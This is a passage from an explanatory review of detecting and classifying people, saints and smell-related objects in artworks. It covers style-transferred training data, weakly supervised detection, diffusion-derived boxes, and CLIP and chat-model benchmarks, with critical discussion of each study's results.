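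Geirhos and colleagues had found a similar result on the PASCAL VOC photographs, where a detector scored 70.7% mAP with the ordinary network and 70.6% with the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Training the network on both sets of images raised the score to 74.0%, and further fine-tuning on ImageNet raised it to 75.1%. Some of that gain may come from the additional training.

Kadish and colleagues took COCO photographs containing people, restyled each to match one randomly chosen painting, and kept the original bounding boxes. Their dataset, StyleCOCO, has 58,672 training images with 239,845 people, about 180 times as many people as the People-Art training set. They used it to fine-tune Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-152 backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

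The detector scored 68% AP50 on the People-Art test set without training on any labelled art. The best earlier score was 58%, from the Fast R-CNN that Westlake and colleagues had fine-tuned on People-Art.

The researchers repeated the training on sets of 1,000 to 58,672 images. Every detector trained on more than 4,000 images beat the earlier record, and most of the improvement came within the first 10,000. Going from 32,000 images to the full set lowered AP50 by 0.4 points but raised AP75 by 2 points. The additional images seem to have improved the fit of the boxes more than the detector's ability to find people.

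Even so, many boxes fitted loosely. AP75 was only 33%, and the average over the COCO thresholds was 36%.

### How much did the restyling contribute?

The 10-point lead over the earlier record does not show how much restyling helped, because the two systems also used different detectors and backbones, and the newer one trained on far more examples of people. Training the same Faster R-CNN on the same COCO photographs without restyling would be a better test, but Kadish and colleagues do not report this control.

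In the comparison, the closest substitute for the missing control is YOLO, which scored 45% on People-Art after training only on photographs. Restyling would have added 23 points if the control also scored 45%, but only 3 if a larger network and more photographs had already raised its score to 65%.

Inoue and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of another method, CycleGAN. Training on photographs translated by CycleGAN improved the same detector by 11 points on clipart but by less than 1 on watercolours, so the benefit of restyling varies widely.

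Most of the paintings that supplied styles for StyleCOCO came from WikiArt, as did most of People-Art. Some test paintings may therefore have supplied colours and textures for the training images, which could have helped the detector even though it never received those paintings' bounding boxes. Leaving out all photographs without people may have hurt it. Kadish and colleagues argued that the background around people provides enough negative examples, but Westlake and colleagues had found that learning from paintings without people improved accuracy.

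Real artworks seem to be more useful when they are available. Springstein, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Human Pose Estimation in Art-historical Images*, made two restyled versions of every COCO photograph and compared training on these with a method that also learned from real art. That method used a teacher-student approach on about 319,000 unlabelled artworks, plus smaller sets with hand-drawn labels. It performed significantly better, and the researchers conclude that restyled photographs don't capture the diversity of historical art. Because the method also used labelled art, the comparison doesn't show how well unlabelled art would work alone.

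On People-Art, the detectors that Schneider and Vollmer trained on labelled artworks scored at least 6 points higher, though they were also newer designs. But 68% was a good result in 2021 for a museum with no labelled art.

### Why stick figures remain difficult

The StyleCOCO detector missed stick figures and many strongly abstract people. Kadish and colleagues attribute this to the restyling, which changes people's colour and texture but barely changes their shapes. In the AdaIN example, the channel's values changed from 2 and 6 to 7 and 13, but the low and high values stayed in the same places. A photographed arm still has two edges after restyling, whereas a stick figure's arm is a single line.

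Restyling addresses only some of the differences between photographs and art. It changes the marks that make up the image, but keeps the camera's perspective and people's poses. An artist might also leave out the hands or enlarge the head, which restyling can't do. For example, a cubist painter might move a seated woman's nose, but restyling a photograph of her as a cubist painting leaves it in place.

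The detector had other problems that shape does not fully explain. In crowded pictures it missed people and placed some boxes far from anyone. In one painting with an empty white area in the middle of a figure, it drew separate boxes around the head, the lower body and the whole person. It also did badly on a print by the Japanese artist Kiyokata Kaburagi. Kadish and colleagues suspect that the paintings used for styles came disproportionately from Europe and North America, but one print is not enough to establish this.

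### Real paintings and restyled photographs teach different things

In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020), Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues compared real paintings with restyled photographs as additional training data. They restyled the photographs using a method that learns the styles of individual artists. They wanted to improve recognition of photographs, so they did not test on art. They trained a small ResNet on PACS and on a larger dataset of materials such as wood and glass, then tested it on photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, and on new photographs from other sources.

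| Training images | PACS, corrupted | PACS, new | Materials, corrupted | Materials, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.2% | 82.6% | 54.7% | 41.3% |
| Photographs and restyled photographs | 87.3% | 77.4% | 62.7% | 34.5% |
| Photographs and paintings | 79.7% | 85.4% | 57.9% | 43.9% |
| All three | 87.3% | 83.5% | 61.5% | 41.5% |

Restyled photographs helped most with corrupted images but lowered accuracy on new photographs, while paintings helped with both. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that a restyled copy shows the same scene from the same viewpoint as the original photograph, so the network sees each scene twice and may fit it too closely. A painting adds a new scene, and the artist has often emphasized the important object and simplified the background. But the gain from paintings on new PACS photographs is small, at 2.9 points, or about ten of the 350 test images.

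Other kinds of art were less useful than paintings. Replacing half of 1,500 PACS photographs with paintings raised accuracy on corrupted images from 76.2% to 79.4%. Replacing them with cartoons lowered it to 75.4%, and with line sketches to 73.9%. On another dataset, more detailed, shaded sketches helped slightly, while quick doodles hurt. Sparse drawings may leave out too much of what a network needs to recognize photographs. They can still be excellent training data for recognizing other drawings, as shown by the large gain on sketches after training on Human-Art.

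Restyling photographs with other photographs also improved robustness to corruption, and on the larger materials dataset it worked about as well as using paintings. Variety in the styles mattered more than whether they were artistic. Testing a version of StyleCOCO with photographic styles would show whether this also holds for detecting people in art.

Some of the benefit came from detail that people can hardly see. When Lin and colleagues filtered the finest detail out of the restyled photographs and retrained the network, the gain in accuracy on noisy images shrank from 18.2 points to 2.1 on the materials dataset. They argue that paintings, by contrast, help mainly through what people can see, but on this dataset the gain from paintings also shrank, from 6.1 points to 1.3. Better results after training on restyled images are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use shape.

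### Choosing the styles and changing the shapes

If the collection to be searched is known in advance, its artworks can supply the styles. Christopher Thomas and Adriana Kovashka proposed this for classification in *Artistic Object Recognition by Unsupervised Style Adaptation* (2018). They selected varied examples from the target art, restyled labelled photographs to match them, and trained a network to produce features that stay the same across the original and restyled photographs. The method needs no labels for the art and can work with as few as ten target images. Kadish and colleagues suggested choosing styles this way for detection but did not try it.

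Better-matched styles still leave the shapes unchanged, but diffusion-based image generators can alter both. A common technique adds noise to a photograph and has the generator remove it while following a prompt such as "a stick-figure drawing of two people". A little noise mainly changes the people's surfaces and preserves their outlines, but with more noise the generator can redraw their bodies. This would give a detector training examples with altered body shapes, which StyleCOCO lacks.

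When a generator redraws the figures, the old boxes may no longer fit. If a redrawn figure is as tall as the original but half as wide, and lies entirely within the old box, the IoU between the old box and the correct new one is 0.5. The generator may also move a person or leave one out. Someone has to correct the boxes, or a detector has to predict new ones and risk training on its own mistakes. AdaIN avoids this work only because it barely changes the figures' shapes and positions.

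## Finding saints, symbols and historical objects in art collections

A detector that drew a correct box around every person in a collection would still label both Saint Sebastian and Saint Jerome "person", while art historians usually want to know who each person is. They identify saints by their attributes, the things tradition gives them. Sebastian has arrows in his body, Jerome has a lion or a cardinal's red hat, and Mary Magdalene has a jar of ointment. *Iconography* is the study of such subjects and how artists represent them.

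Many museums record subjects with Iconclass, a classification system that had over 28,000 concepts by 2021, according to Marx, Zinnen and colleagues in *Seeing Smell*. Saint Sebastian has the code 11H(SEBASTIAN) and the Virgin Mary 11F. Someone has to assign these codes, and many artworks have none. Only 12.6% of the 4,712 images in ODOR, a dataset of smell-related objects, came with an Iconclass code.

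Some questions also require knowing where things are in a picture. Art historians have studied whether a viewer reading an Annunciation from left to right sees the angel Gabriel or Mary first. They also count the nails in crucifixions to help date the works, because artists began to replace four nails with three in the mid-13th century.

Besides differing from photographs in style, artworks show things such as dragons, angels and censers (incense burners) that are rare or absent in the usual photographic datasets, so a detector trained on those datasets has no label for them. Restyling the photographs as paintings doesn't help, because none of them show the object.

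### Learning where a saint is from a label for the whole painting

*Weakly Supervised Object Detection in Artworks* (Gonthier et al., 2018) introduced IconArt, a set of 5,955 paintings from the 11th to the 20th century. It covers seven subjects, including angels, ruins and Saint Sebastian. The training images are labeled with the subjects they contain, but have no boxes marking where those subjects appear. The researchers drew boxes only on 1,480 test images, to measure how well their method located each subject.

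They used *multiple-instance learning*, which treats a painting as a collection of regions. If the label "angel" applies, at least one region should contain an angel. If it doesn't, none should. The method has four steps:

1. A Faster R-CNN trained on COCO photographs proposes 300 regions per painting and describes each one with 2,048 numbers.
2. A simple classifier multiplies these numbers by a set of weights and adds them up to give each region a score.
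3. Only the highest-scoring region in each painting counts. Training adjusts the weights to raise this score in paintings with an angel and lower it in paintings without one.
4. In a new painting, every region with a positive score becomes a detection, after the program has removed near-duplicates.

In a slightly simplified form, training minimizes

L = Σ<sub>i</sub> (−y<sub>i</sub> ÷ n<sub>i</sub>) × tanh(max<sub>k</sub>(w · x<sub>ik</sub> + b)) + C‖w‖²

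Here x<sub>ik</sub> describes region k of painting i, w is the set of weights and b is a constant. The label y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the painting shows the subject and −1 if it doesn't, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number of training paintings with the same label. The function tanh limits how much any one painting can affect the result, and the last term penalizes large weights. The full version also gives more influence to regions that Faster R-CNN rates as likely to contain some object.

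Suppose two numbers describe each region, one for wings and one for leaves. A painting with an angel has an angel region (1, 0) and a tree region (0, 1). A landscape without angels has only a tree region (0, 1). Let b be −0.5 and ignore the last term. If the weights count only leaves, the tree is the best region in both paintings, with a score of 0.5, and L is 0. If they count only wings, the best score is 0.5 in the angel painting and −0.5 in the landscape, and L is about −0.92. Training therefore favours wings, even though nobody marked where the angel is.

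By the same logic, the method can learn to detect the wrong object. If every painting of an angel also had a golden cloud and no other painting did, weights for clouds would work as well as weights for angels. Paintings of Mary pose a similar problem because she so often holds the Child.

These are the AP scores for the version of the method with a tuned value of C:

| Subject | Training paintings | Classification | Detection, IoU 0.5 | Detection, IoU 0.1 |
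|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucifixion | 86 | 80.2% | 32.6% | 74.4% |
| Nudity | 956 | 66.3% | 23.5% | 31.2% |
| Child Jesus | 755 | 68.9% | 17.7% | 41.2% |
| Saint Sebastian | 75 | 14.8% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| Mary | 1,065 | 71.4% | 4.8% | 46.3% |
| Angel | 600 | 61.0% | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| Ruins | 234 | 51.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| Mean | | 59.2% | 13.2% | 33.6% |

The method was much better at recognizing that a painting showed a subject than at drawing a box around it. The detection score for Mary rises from 4.8% to 46.3% when a loose overlap with the correct box is enough, so the method often found roughly the right area. Gonthier and colleagues observed that it often boxed too large a region or a whole group of figures. For nudity, a part of the body can be more distinctive than the whole. Angels are hard to detect partly because they overlap, and test paintings with angels have four on average.

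The number of examples doesn't explain the order of the scores. Crucifixions scored highest despite having only 86 training paintings, presumably because a body on a cross looks much the same in most of them.

The same method did well on more familiar objects. It scored 55.4% on People-Art without using that dataset's bounding boxes, close to the 59% that Westlake and colleagues had reached with them, so artistic style alone can't explain the 13.2% on IconArt. COCO has boxes around whole people, which help propose regions in People-Art, but it has none around ruins or crucifixions.

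### What a classifier of saints relies on

ArtDL, a much larger dataset, has 42,479 images of artworks labelled for ten saints, including the Virgin Mary. In *A Data Set and a Convolutional Model for Iconography Classification in Paintings*, Milani and Fraternali (2020) took the labels from keywords in titles, descriptions and other catalogue data. They checked about 30% of the images by hand and found misleading keywords in 5% of cases. Some paintings also lack labels for saints who are plainly present.

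The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on paintings with exactly one of the ten labels. Its mean AP was 72.7%. The table gives results for seven of the saints. The last column shows how many test paintings the network labeled as each saint, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Saint | Test paintings | Precision | Recall | Paintings given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
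| Virgin Mary | 1,189 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 1,163 |
| Sebastian | 56 | 91.1% | 73.2% | 45 |
| Mary Magdalene | 90 | 79.3% | 72.2% | 82 |
| Jerome | 118 | 70.8% | 78.0% | 130 |
| John the Baptist | 99 | 58.1% | 79.8% | 136 |
| Paul | 52 | 54.5% | 34.6% | 33 |
| Dominic | 29 | 50.0% | 65.5% | 38 |

Sebastian and Paul appear in similar numbers of paintings, but the network found 73% of the Sebastians and only 35% of the Pauls. Milani and Fraternali attribute this gap to the saints' symbols. Artists nearly always painted Sebastian with his arrows, but they often showed Paul as just a bearded man, without his sword.

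*Class activation maps* show which areas of a painting contributed most to the network's answer. The network's last layer gives every location in the painting a score for each saint, and the map plots these scores. In the published examples, the strongest areas include Mary Magdalene's jar, Jerome's lion, Sebastian's arrows and the white cord of Francis of Assisi's habit. Sebastian's bare torso contributed little, which makes sense because Christ is also often bare-chested. For Mary, the map covers both her veiled head and the Child, so the network uses the Child as well as her own appearance to identify her.

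These maps are encouraging, but they are only a handful of examples chosen by the researchers. A stronger test would be to paint out the arrows in many pictures of Sebastian and measure how often the network's answer changes.

The results for Sebastian also show how much the number of training paintings matters. His classification AP was 82% on ArtDL but no more than 27% for any method on IconArt, although he appears in about 3% of the test paintings in both. ArtDL had several hundred training paintings of him, while IconArt had 75. The comparison isn't exact, because Milani and Fraternali also fine-tuned their network on art and Gonthier and colleagues did not.

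### DEArt: angels and dragons alongside dogs and books

Reshetnikov, More Lopez and Marinescu (2022), in *DEArt*, drew boxes around objects of 69 classes (70 in later papers) in about 15,000 European paintings from the 12th to the 18th century. They began with the COCO classes and removed those whose names, according to a dictionary, came into use after 1800. This left in some unexpected classes, such as "TV", which once meant a kind of manuscript annotation. They then used Wikimedia Commons categories to keep the classes that occur in paintings and to add new ones, such as angels. Over 50 of the final classes don't appear in other datasets.

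A Faster R-CNN trained first on COCO and then on DEArt had a mean AP50 of 31.2%. Sixteen classes occur in both datasets, which allows a comparison with a detector trained only on COCO's photographs. These are some of the results on DEArt's test paintings:

| Object | Trained on COCO | Trained on DEArt |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 25% | 68% |
| Elephant | 21% | 56% |
| Dog | 12% | 45% |
| Book | 5% | 34% |
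| Horse | 20% | 34% |
| Cow | 23% | 33% |
| Cat | 4% | 21% |
| Zebra | 89% | 91% |
| Orange | 40% | 9% |

The average over all 16 classes rises from about 19% to 34%. Since the objects are the same in both columns, this gain is better evidence of a difference between photographs and paintings than a low score on saints or dragons. But part of the gain may come from differences in labelling, because DEArt has separate classes for some kinds of people, and a COCO detector that labels a knight "person" probably loses points. The score for zebras barely changes, perhaps because their stripes look alike in any medium, but scores for rare classes like zebras and oranges may depend on very few test objects.

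The published averages also imply a mean of about 30% for the 53 classes missing from COCO, only slightly below the 34% for everyday objects. With enough labelled boxes to train on, detectors seem to find angels and dragons about as well as things that can be photographed.

### ODOR: 139 kinds of object related to smell

The ODOR dataset comes from Odeuropa, a European project on the history of smell. *Smelly, Dense, and Spreaded* (Zinnen, Madhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset's 38,116 bounding boxes in 139 classes, including 30 kinds of flower, 17 of fruit and 14 of drinking vessel. Historians of smell need this detail because a hyacinth and a rose have different scents, and a coffeepot and a beer mug suggest different drinks.

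The average picture has 8.1 boxes. The objects are spread across the whole canvas, whereas in other art datasets they cluster near the centre. Many are small and partly hidden, such as apples in a heap. The project originally used 227 classes, but the researchers removed any that had fewer than 16 examples or appeared in fewer than three pictures.

They fine-tuned several detectors on 4,264 of the pictures and tested them on the other 448. These scores are averaged over the stricter COCO thresholds:

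| Detector | All 139 classes | Broad categories only | Small objects | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 10.1% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.9% | 15.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin-L | 19.0% | 27.2% | 11.6% | 20.4% | 30.8% |
| YOLOv8-L | 18.5% | 26.5% | 12.2% | 21.3% | 30.1% |
| DINO, FocalNet-L | 22.6% | 32.5% | 12.2% | 24.3% | 40.3% |

DINO, the transformer detector also tested on Human-Art, performed best here, with an AP50 of 36.5%. A better backbone nearly doubled Faster R-CNN's score.

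### How much of the difficulty comes from art?

Much of the shortfall in DINO's AP of 22.6% has causes other than the difficulty of detecting objects in paintings. One is that the classes are finely divided. When Zinnen and colleagues used broad categories, so that any flower counted as a match for any other flower, DINO's score rose to 32.5%. In one picture of a bouquet, it located most blossoms well but often got the species wrong. It scored 28.8% on that picture, and 53.2% when the species was ignored.

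The rise from 22.6% to 32.5% is only a rough measure of how much fine classes lower the score, because merging classes also changes what goes into the average. Flowers make up 30 of the 139 detailed classes but only one of the 19 broad categories. If flowers are especially hard to detect, combining them raises the average even if the detections of other objects stay the same.

Object size matters at least as much. DINO scored 40.3% on large objects and 12.2% on small ones, which cover less than 32 × 32 pixels. Small objects are also hard to detect in photographs because they contain few pixels. Higher-resolution scans could fix part of the problem, since ODOR's images average only about 650 pixels in each direction.

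A shortage of examples explains less than one might expect. DINO scored 67.4% on lizards after 31 training examples, but 13.8% on grapes after 1,576. Grapes grow in bunches and hide one another. Across all classes, the correlation between AP and the number of training examples was 0.38, and between AP and average size 0.43. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.)

Whether an object is common in modern photographs also seems to matter little. Censers scored 60.8% with 52 training examples, while hyacinths, which are easy to photograph today, scored zero with 25, even though they were large in the test pictures.

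None of this shows how much accuracy the detectors lose because the pictures are artworks. For that, Zinnen and colleagues would have had to test detectors on photographs of the same 139 classes, with objects of similar size and equally crowded scenes. An earlier Odeuropa experiment comes closer. Zinnen and Christlein (2022), in *Object Detection/Image analysis version 1*, used an early set of 1,126 artworks with 29 classes. Before fine-tuning a detector on these, they gave it an extra round of training on one of three other datasets, which they had cut to the same size:

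| Extra training | Same objects? | Art? | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.8% |
| Open Images | yes | no | 23.3% |
| IconArt | no | yes | 22.6% |
| People-Art | no | yes | 21.9% |

Extra training on photographs of the target objects helped about as much as extra training on artworks showing other objects. This may mean that unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar styles contribute about equally to the difficulty. But the starting network had only learned to classify images, so any training in drawing boxes around objects might have helped. Extra training on photographs of unrelated objects would have tested this. The gain also did not appear on a larger version of the dataset, and restyling the extra images with AdaIN did not improve results further.

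### Boxes from an image generator

Drawing boxes around saints takes expertise as well as time, since an annotator must be able to tell Francis from Dominic. Ramos, Gonthier and colleagues (2024), in *No Annotations for Object Detection in Art through Stable Diffusion*, presented NADA, a method that gets its boxes from an image generator without training it further:

1. A separate model names the subjects in the painting. It can be a small classifier trained on image-level labels, or a chat model that picks from a list without any training on the dataset.
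2. The program writes a prompt that contains one of the names, such as "Mary". It then searches for the random noise from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the painting, given this prompt.
3. Stable Diffusion regenerates the painting. While it does so, the program records the *cross-attention* between the word and each patch of the image, a measure of how much the word influences that patch.
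4. The program averages these values into a map, keeps the areas with high values and draws boxes around them.

Ramos and colleagues tested NADA on IconArt and on ArtDL 2.0, a version of ArtDL with some boxes. The table gives AP50, including a test in which they supplied the correct names:

| Method | ArtDL 2.0 | IconArt |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method with image-level labels | 41.5% | 16.6% |
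| NADA, classifier trained on image-level labels | 45.8% | 13.8% |
| NADA, chat model without training | 21.8% | 15.1% |
| NADA, correct names supplied | 61.3% | 18.7% |

The earlier method in the first row turns activation maps like those of Milani and Fraternali into boxes, then trains a detector on them.

Ramos and colleagues conclude that much of NADA's performance depends on naming the right subjects. This is true of ArtDL 2.0, where correct names nearly tripled the score of the version without training. On IconArt, correct names added less than 4 points, so most of the difficulty there is in drawing the boxes. Most ArtDL pictures have a single labelled subject, while IconArt's often have several.

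The prompts also simplify the task for Stable Diffusion. For IconArt, the researchers replaced "Saint Sebastian" with "person" and "Child Jesus" with "baby". In a painting of archers shooting Sebastian, the prompt "person" would describe both the saint and the archers.

NADA can look for things outside any fixed list, and the paper shows examples of it finding dragons, shields and a melting skull in WikiArt paintings. These examples were selected and have no scores, and Stable Diffusion may have learned such subjects from artworks in its training data. The method is also slow because it needs 500 steps to find the noise for each picture and prompt.

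*Context-Infused Visual Grounding for Art* (2024) uses a work's title and description to locate the objects they mention. The method suits museums that have written good descriptions, but many haven't. Nearly all of ODOR's images came with a title, but only 3.8% had a description.

### Counting roses

Historians can use detections to trace objects across more pictures than anyone could look through. In *More than the Name of the Rose*, van Erp, Tullett and colleagues (2023) analysed how common roses were in still lifes over four centuries. The Odeuropa project's computer vision also detected gloves, which people once perfumed to hide the bad smell of tanned leather, and this led to a scented tour of the museum in Ulm. The project's online *Smell Explorer* draws on 23,000 images and 62,000 historical texts.

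Other researchers have worked with body poses instead of objects. Leonardo Impett and colleagues grouped similar poses to study *Pathosformeln*, the art historian Aby Warburg's term for gestures that artists reuse to express strong emotion. *SniffyArt* (2023) covers gestures of smelling and provides bounding boxes, joint positions and gesture labels for nearly 2,000 people in artworks.

False detections are a bigger problem when counting pictures than when searching for them. A curator looking for gloves can discard the false results, but they stay in a count unless someone checks for them. The ArtDL test set has 52 paintings of Paul and 29 of Dominic, but the network labelled 33 as Paul and 38 as Dominic. A historian relying on these labels would conclude that Dominic was the more popular subject.

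Half of those 38 Dominic predictions are wrong, and about 16 of the images actually show the Virgin Mary. Those 16 are only 1.3% of the 1,189 images of Mary in the test set. When one subject is far more common than another, even a low error rate on the common one can distort the count of the rare one.

Counts over time can also mislead, because the errors may change along with the art. Suppose a detector labels 60% of roses and 20% of peonies as roses. If a sample from one century contains 100 of each flower, the detector counts 80 roses. If the next century's sample contains 100 roses and 300 peonies, it counts 120. Roses appear to have become 50% more common, although only the peonies increased. Such confusion is likely in practice. In 2022, the best Odeuropa detector averaged 2.3% AP on individual kinds of flower, compared with 51.6% on pomanders, the perfumed pendants that people wore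 against disease. Several detectors also labelled a teapot as a jug, which could hide the spread of tea drinking.

Changes in style can have the same effect. Marx and colleagues expect detectors to work fairly well on realistic Dutch still lifes but poorly on Monet's painting of the smoke-filled Gare Saint-Lazare. If an object seems to become less common after 1860, the cause might therefore just be looser brushwork. Researchers could detect this by checking a random sample from each period by hand, and could then use the measured error rates to correct the totals.

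Gestures are even harder to identify. In early trials by Marx and colleagues, pose estimation detected people pinching their noses but also wrongly flagged hands clasped in prayer. In a collection with many altarpieces, such errors could outnumber the correct matches.

Even a correct detection can mislead a historian about what an object meant. A woman with a dog could stand for the sense of smell in the 16th century, but Odeuropa's *Finding references to smell in artworks* points out that the dog in Jan van Eyck's *Arnolfini Portrait* (1434) represents fidelity. A painted fly may suggest decay, or the artist may have added it to show off. Gloves in early and late portraits may look alike but would have smelled different, because tanners used chromium salts instead of urine and manure after the mid-19th century.

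## CLIP and large vision-language models on artworks

The ArtDL network was trained on thousands of labelled paintings to recognize ten saints. Vision-language models, including CLIP and chat models that accept images, can attempt the same task given only a list of the saints' names.

### How CLIP learns to match pictures with text

CLIP contains an image encoder network, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder network, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. CLIP treats the two lists as vectors and measures their similarity as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

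OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model in 2021, describes the training task as picking the text that really accompanied an image from 32,768 candidates. As *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, a batch of N images and their N texts contains N real pairs and N² − N wrong ones. Three images thus give three real pairs and six wrong ones, while 32,768 images give more than a billion wrong ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the others. For image i, it minimizes

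L<sub>i</sub> = −ln [e<sup>s<sub>ii</sub> ÷ T</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>ij</sub> ÷ T</sup>]

where s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between image i and text j. The temperature T is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. A second term does the same for each text across all the images.

This procedure treats photographs and artworks the same way. A photograph and an engraving of a horse may both come with texts that mention a horse, so training moves both images towards similar texts and therefore towards each other.

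Google trained SigLIP, a later model, to judge separately whether each image-text pair matches, rather than to pick the matching text from several. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, as trained with a mixture of objectives.

### One painting and three captions

To classify a painting with CLIP, a user writes a caption for each possible answer and takes the one with the highest similarity. Suppose the painting shows a steam train in fog and T is 0.01. With invented similarities, the result might be:

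| Caption | Similarity | Similarity ÷ T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a painting of a train" | 0.26 | 26 | 87.6% |
| "a painting of a ship" | 0.24 | 24 | 11.9% |
| "a painting of a horse" | 0.21 | 21 | 0.6% |

The probabilities come from the fraction inside the training formula. If these were the three texts in a training batch and the first was the one paired with the image, the loss for this image would be −ln 0.876, or 0.13. If the second was the paired text, the loss would be 2.13 and training would change the encoders much more.

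CLIP's probabilities always add up to 100%, so it would also choose one of these captions for a painting of a cow. SigLIP can give all three a low probability. The captions' wording also affects the result, and OpenAI warns that finding a good prompt can take trial and error.

Unlike GLIP and Grounding DINO, CLIP used in this way classifies the whole picture and draws no boxes.

### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

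Two test sets measure how well ImageNet classifiers recognize objects in other kinds of depiction. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, sculptures and tattoos. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, describes it as emphasizing shape over texture. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

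In 2021, OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The two were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but far apart on renditions. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, give more recent scores for models of the same general kind, including their own:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
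|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | 76.2% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | 76.2% | 88.9% | 60.2% |
| SigLIP L/16 | 82.1% | 95.0% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% |
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% |

Scores on ImageNet-R can exceed those on photographs because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes. ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as the photographs, so it is a better measure of how much accuracy models lose on artworks. The ResNet lost 51 points between photographs and sketches, CLIP lost 16, and SigLIP 2 lost fewer than 8. Some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, since ImageNet includes many dog breeds and a black-and-white sketch can't show the colour of a coat.

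CLIP scored 51 points higher than the ResNet on the renditions in ImageNet-R, a much larger gain than those from altering the training photographs. Basart reports that combining two methods of alteration, one of which distorts photographs with neural networks, improved results on ImageNet-R by just over 10 points.

Another experiment suggests that networks trained on ImageNet learn cues that work mainly on ImageNet. In it, OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 percentage points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve.

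CLIP's training images included art, which may partly explain its ability to handle renditions. More art is unlikely to explain all the later progress, however. When Bolya and colleagues changed the training method but kept the same training images, the average score on six tests, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, rose more than accuracy on ImageNet photographs. For example, adding a final training stage with larger images raised the average by 1.4 points and the ImageNet score by 0.5.

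### How chat models differ

A chat model also begins with an image encoder. In the usual design, a connecting layer converts the encoder's output into vectors like those a language model uses for words (Padó and Thomas, 2025, *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*). The language model then generates text in response to the picture and the user's question.

Many chat models therefore contain an encoder trained much like CLIP. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared encoders for this purpose, and SigLIP 2 models took the top nine places. OpenAI and Google do not disclose the full design of GPT and Gemini.

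The language model can use its knowledge to identify an old man with a lion and a red hat as Jerome, and users can ask about things outside any prepared list. The model can also report things that are not in the picture.

A vision-language model that can name an object may still be unable to draw an accurate box around it. *LMM-Det* (2025) found that LLaVA, an early open chat model, returned only a few boxes per request on COCO's photographs, most of them inaccurate.

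### Ten saints in three collections

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Scenarios*, tested both kinds of model on images of saints. They used ArtDL's 1,864 test images, 863 images from an Iconclass test set and 718 paintings from Wikidata. Each collection covered ten saints, including the Virgin Mary, and each picture had one correct answer.

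In the first test, the models chose from a list of saints' names. In the second, the list also included each saint's usual attributes, such as Mary Magdalene's book or crown. The table gives accuracy with names alone, then with descriptions. The ResNet-50 networks in the last row learned from labelled pictures in each collection.

| Model | ArtDL | Iconclass set | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% / 90% | 83% / 85% | 46% / 45% |
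| GPT-4o | 86% / 87% | 75% / 75% | 46% / 45% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 54% / 71% | 59% / 53% | 66% / 60% |
| SigLIP L/16 | 54% / 72% | 49% / 39% | 60% / 44% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31% / 44% | 40% / 35% | 57% / 57% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the collection | 84% | 40% | 44% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90.45% on ArtDL without training for the task, compared with 84.44% for the ResNet-50. But 1,189 of the 1,864 test images show the Virgin Mary, so a program that always answered "Mary" would score 64%. CLIP scored below 64% in both tests, and SigLIP scored above it only with descriptions. Averaging accuracy over the ten saints would show how well the models recognize the rarer ones.

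The ResNet scores on the other two collections are weak baselines. Those networks trained on about 690 and 560 images, and the researchers tested them on the remaining fifth of each collection, where one percentage point is less than two images.

Spinaci and colleagues conclude that descriptions generally improved accuracy. They did on ArtDL, where SigLIP L/16 gained 18 points, but the same model lost 10 points on the Iconclass set and 16 on Wikidata. The study cites CLIP ViT-L/14 as improving from 40.00% to 42.81% on the Iconclass set, but descriptions lowered that model's score to 35.44%. The 42.81% comes from a third test, in which the researchers fine-tuned the model's last layer on five labelled examples.

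In that third test, the chat models received the five labelled pictures in the prompt. The pictures seldom helped much, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ArtDL fell to 86.59%. They showed the five saints on which performance had been worst, so they may have biased the model towards uncommon answers.

Choosing from ten names is also easier than cataloguing, where the list is open and a painting may show several saints. *EduArt* (2026), a test of art-historical knowledge, found that models scoring above 94% on multiple-choice questions could score below 25% when they had to complete a text themselves.

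### Why did the same painting get different answers?

The chat models' low scores on Wikidata are hard to reconcile with their results elsewhere. CLIP and SigLIP did better with names alone on Wikidata than on ArtDL, so Wikidata's paintings are not obviously harder. Some paintings even appear in both. Spinaci and colleagues found 36 pairs of near-identical images across the collections, mostly between ArtDL and Wikidata.

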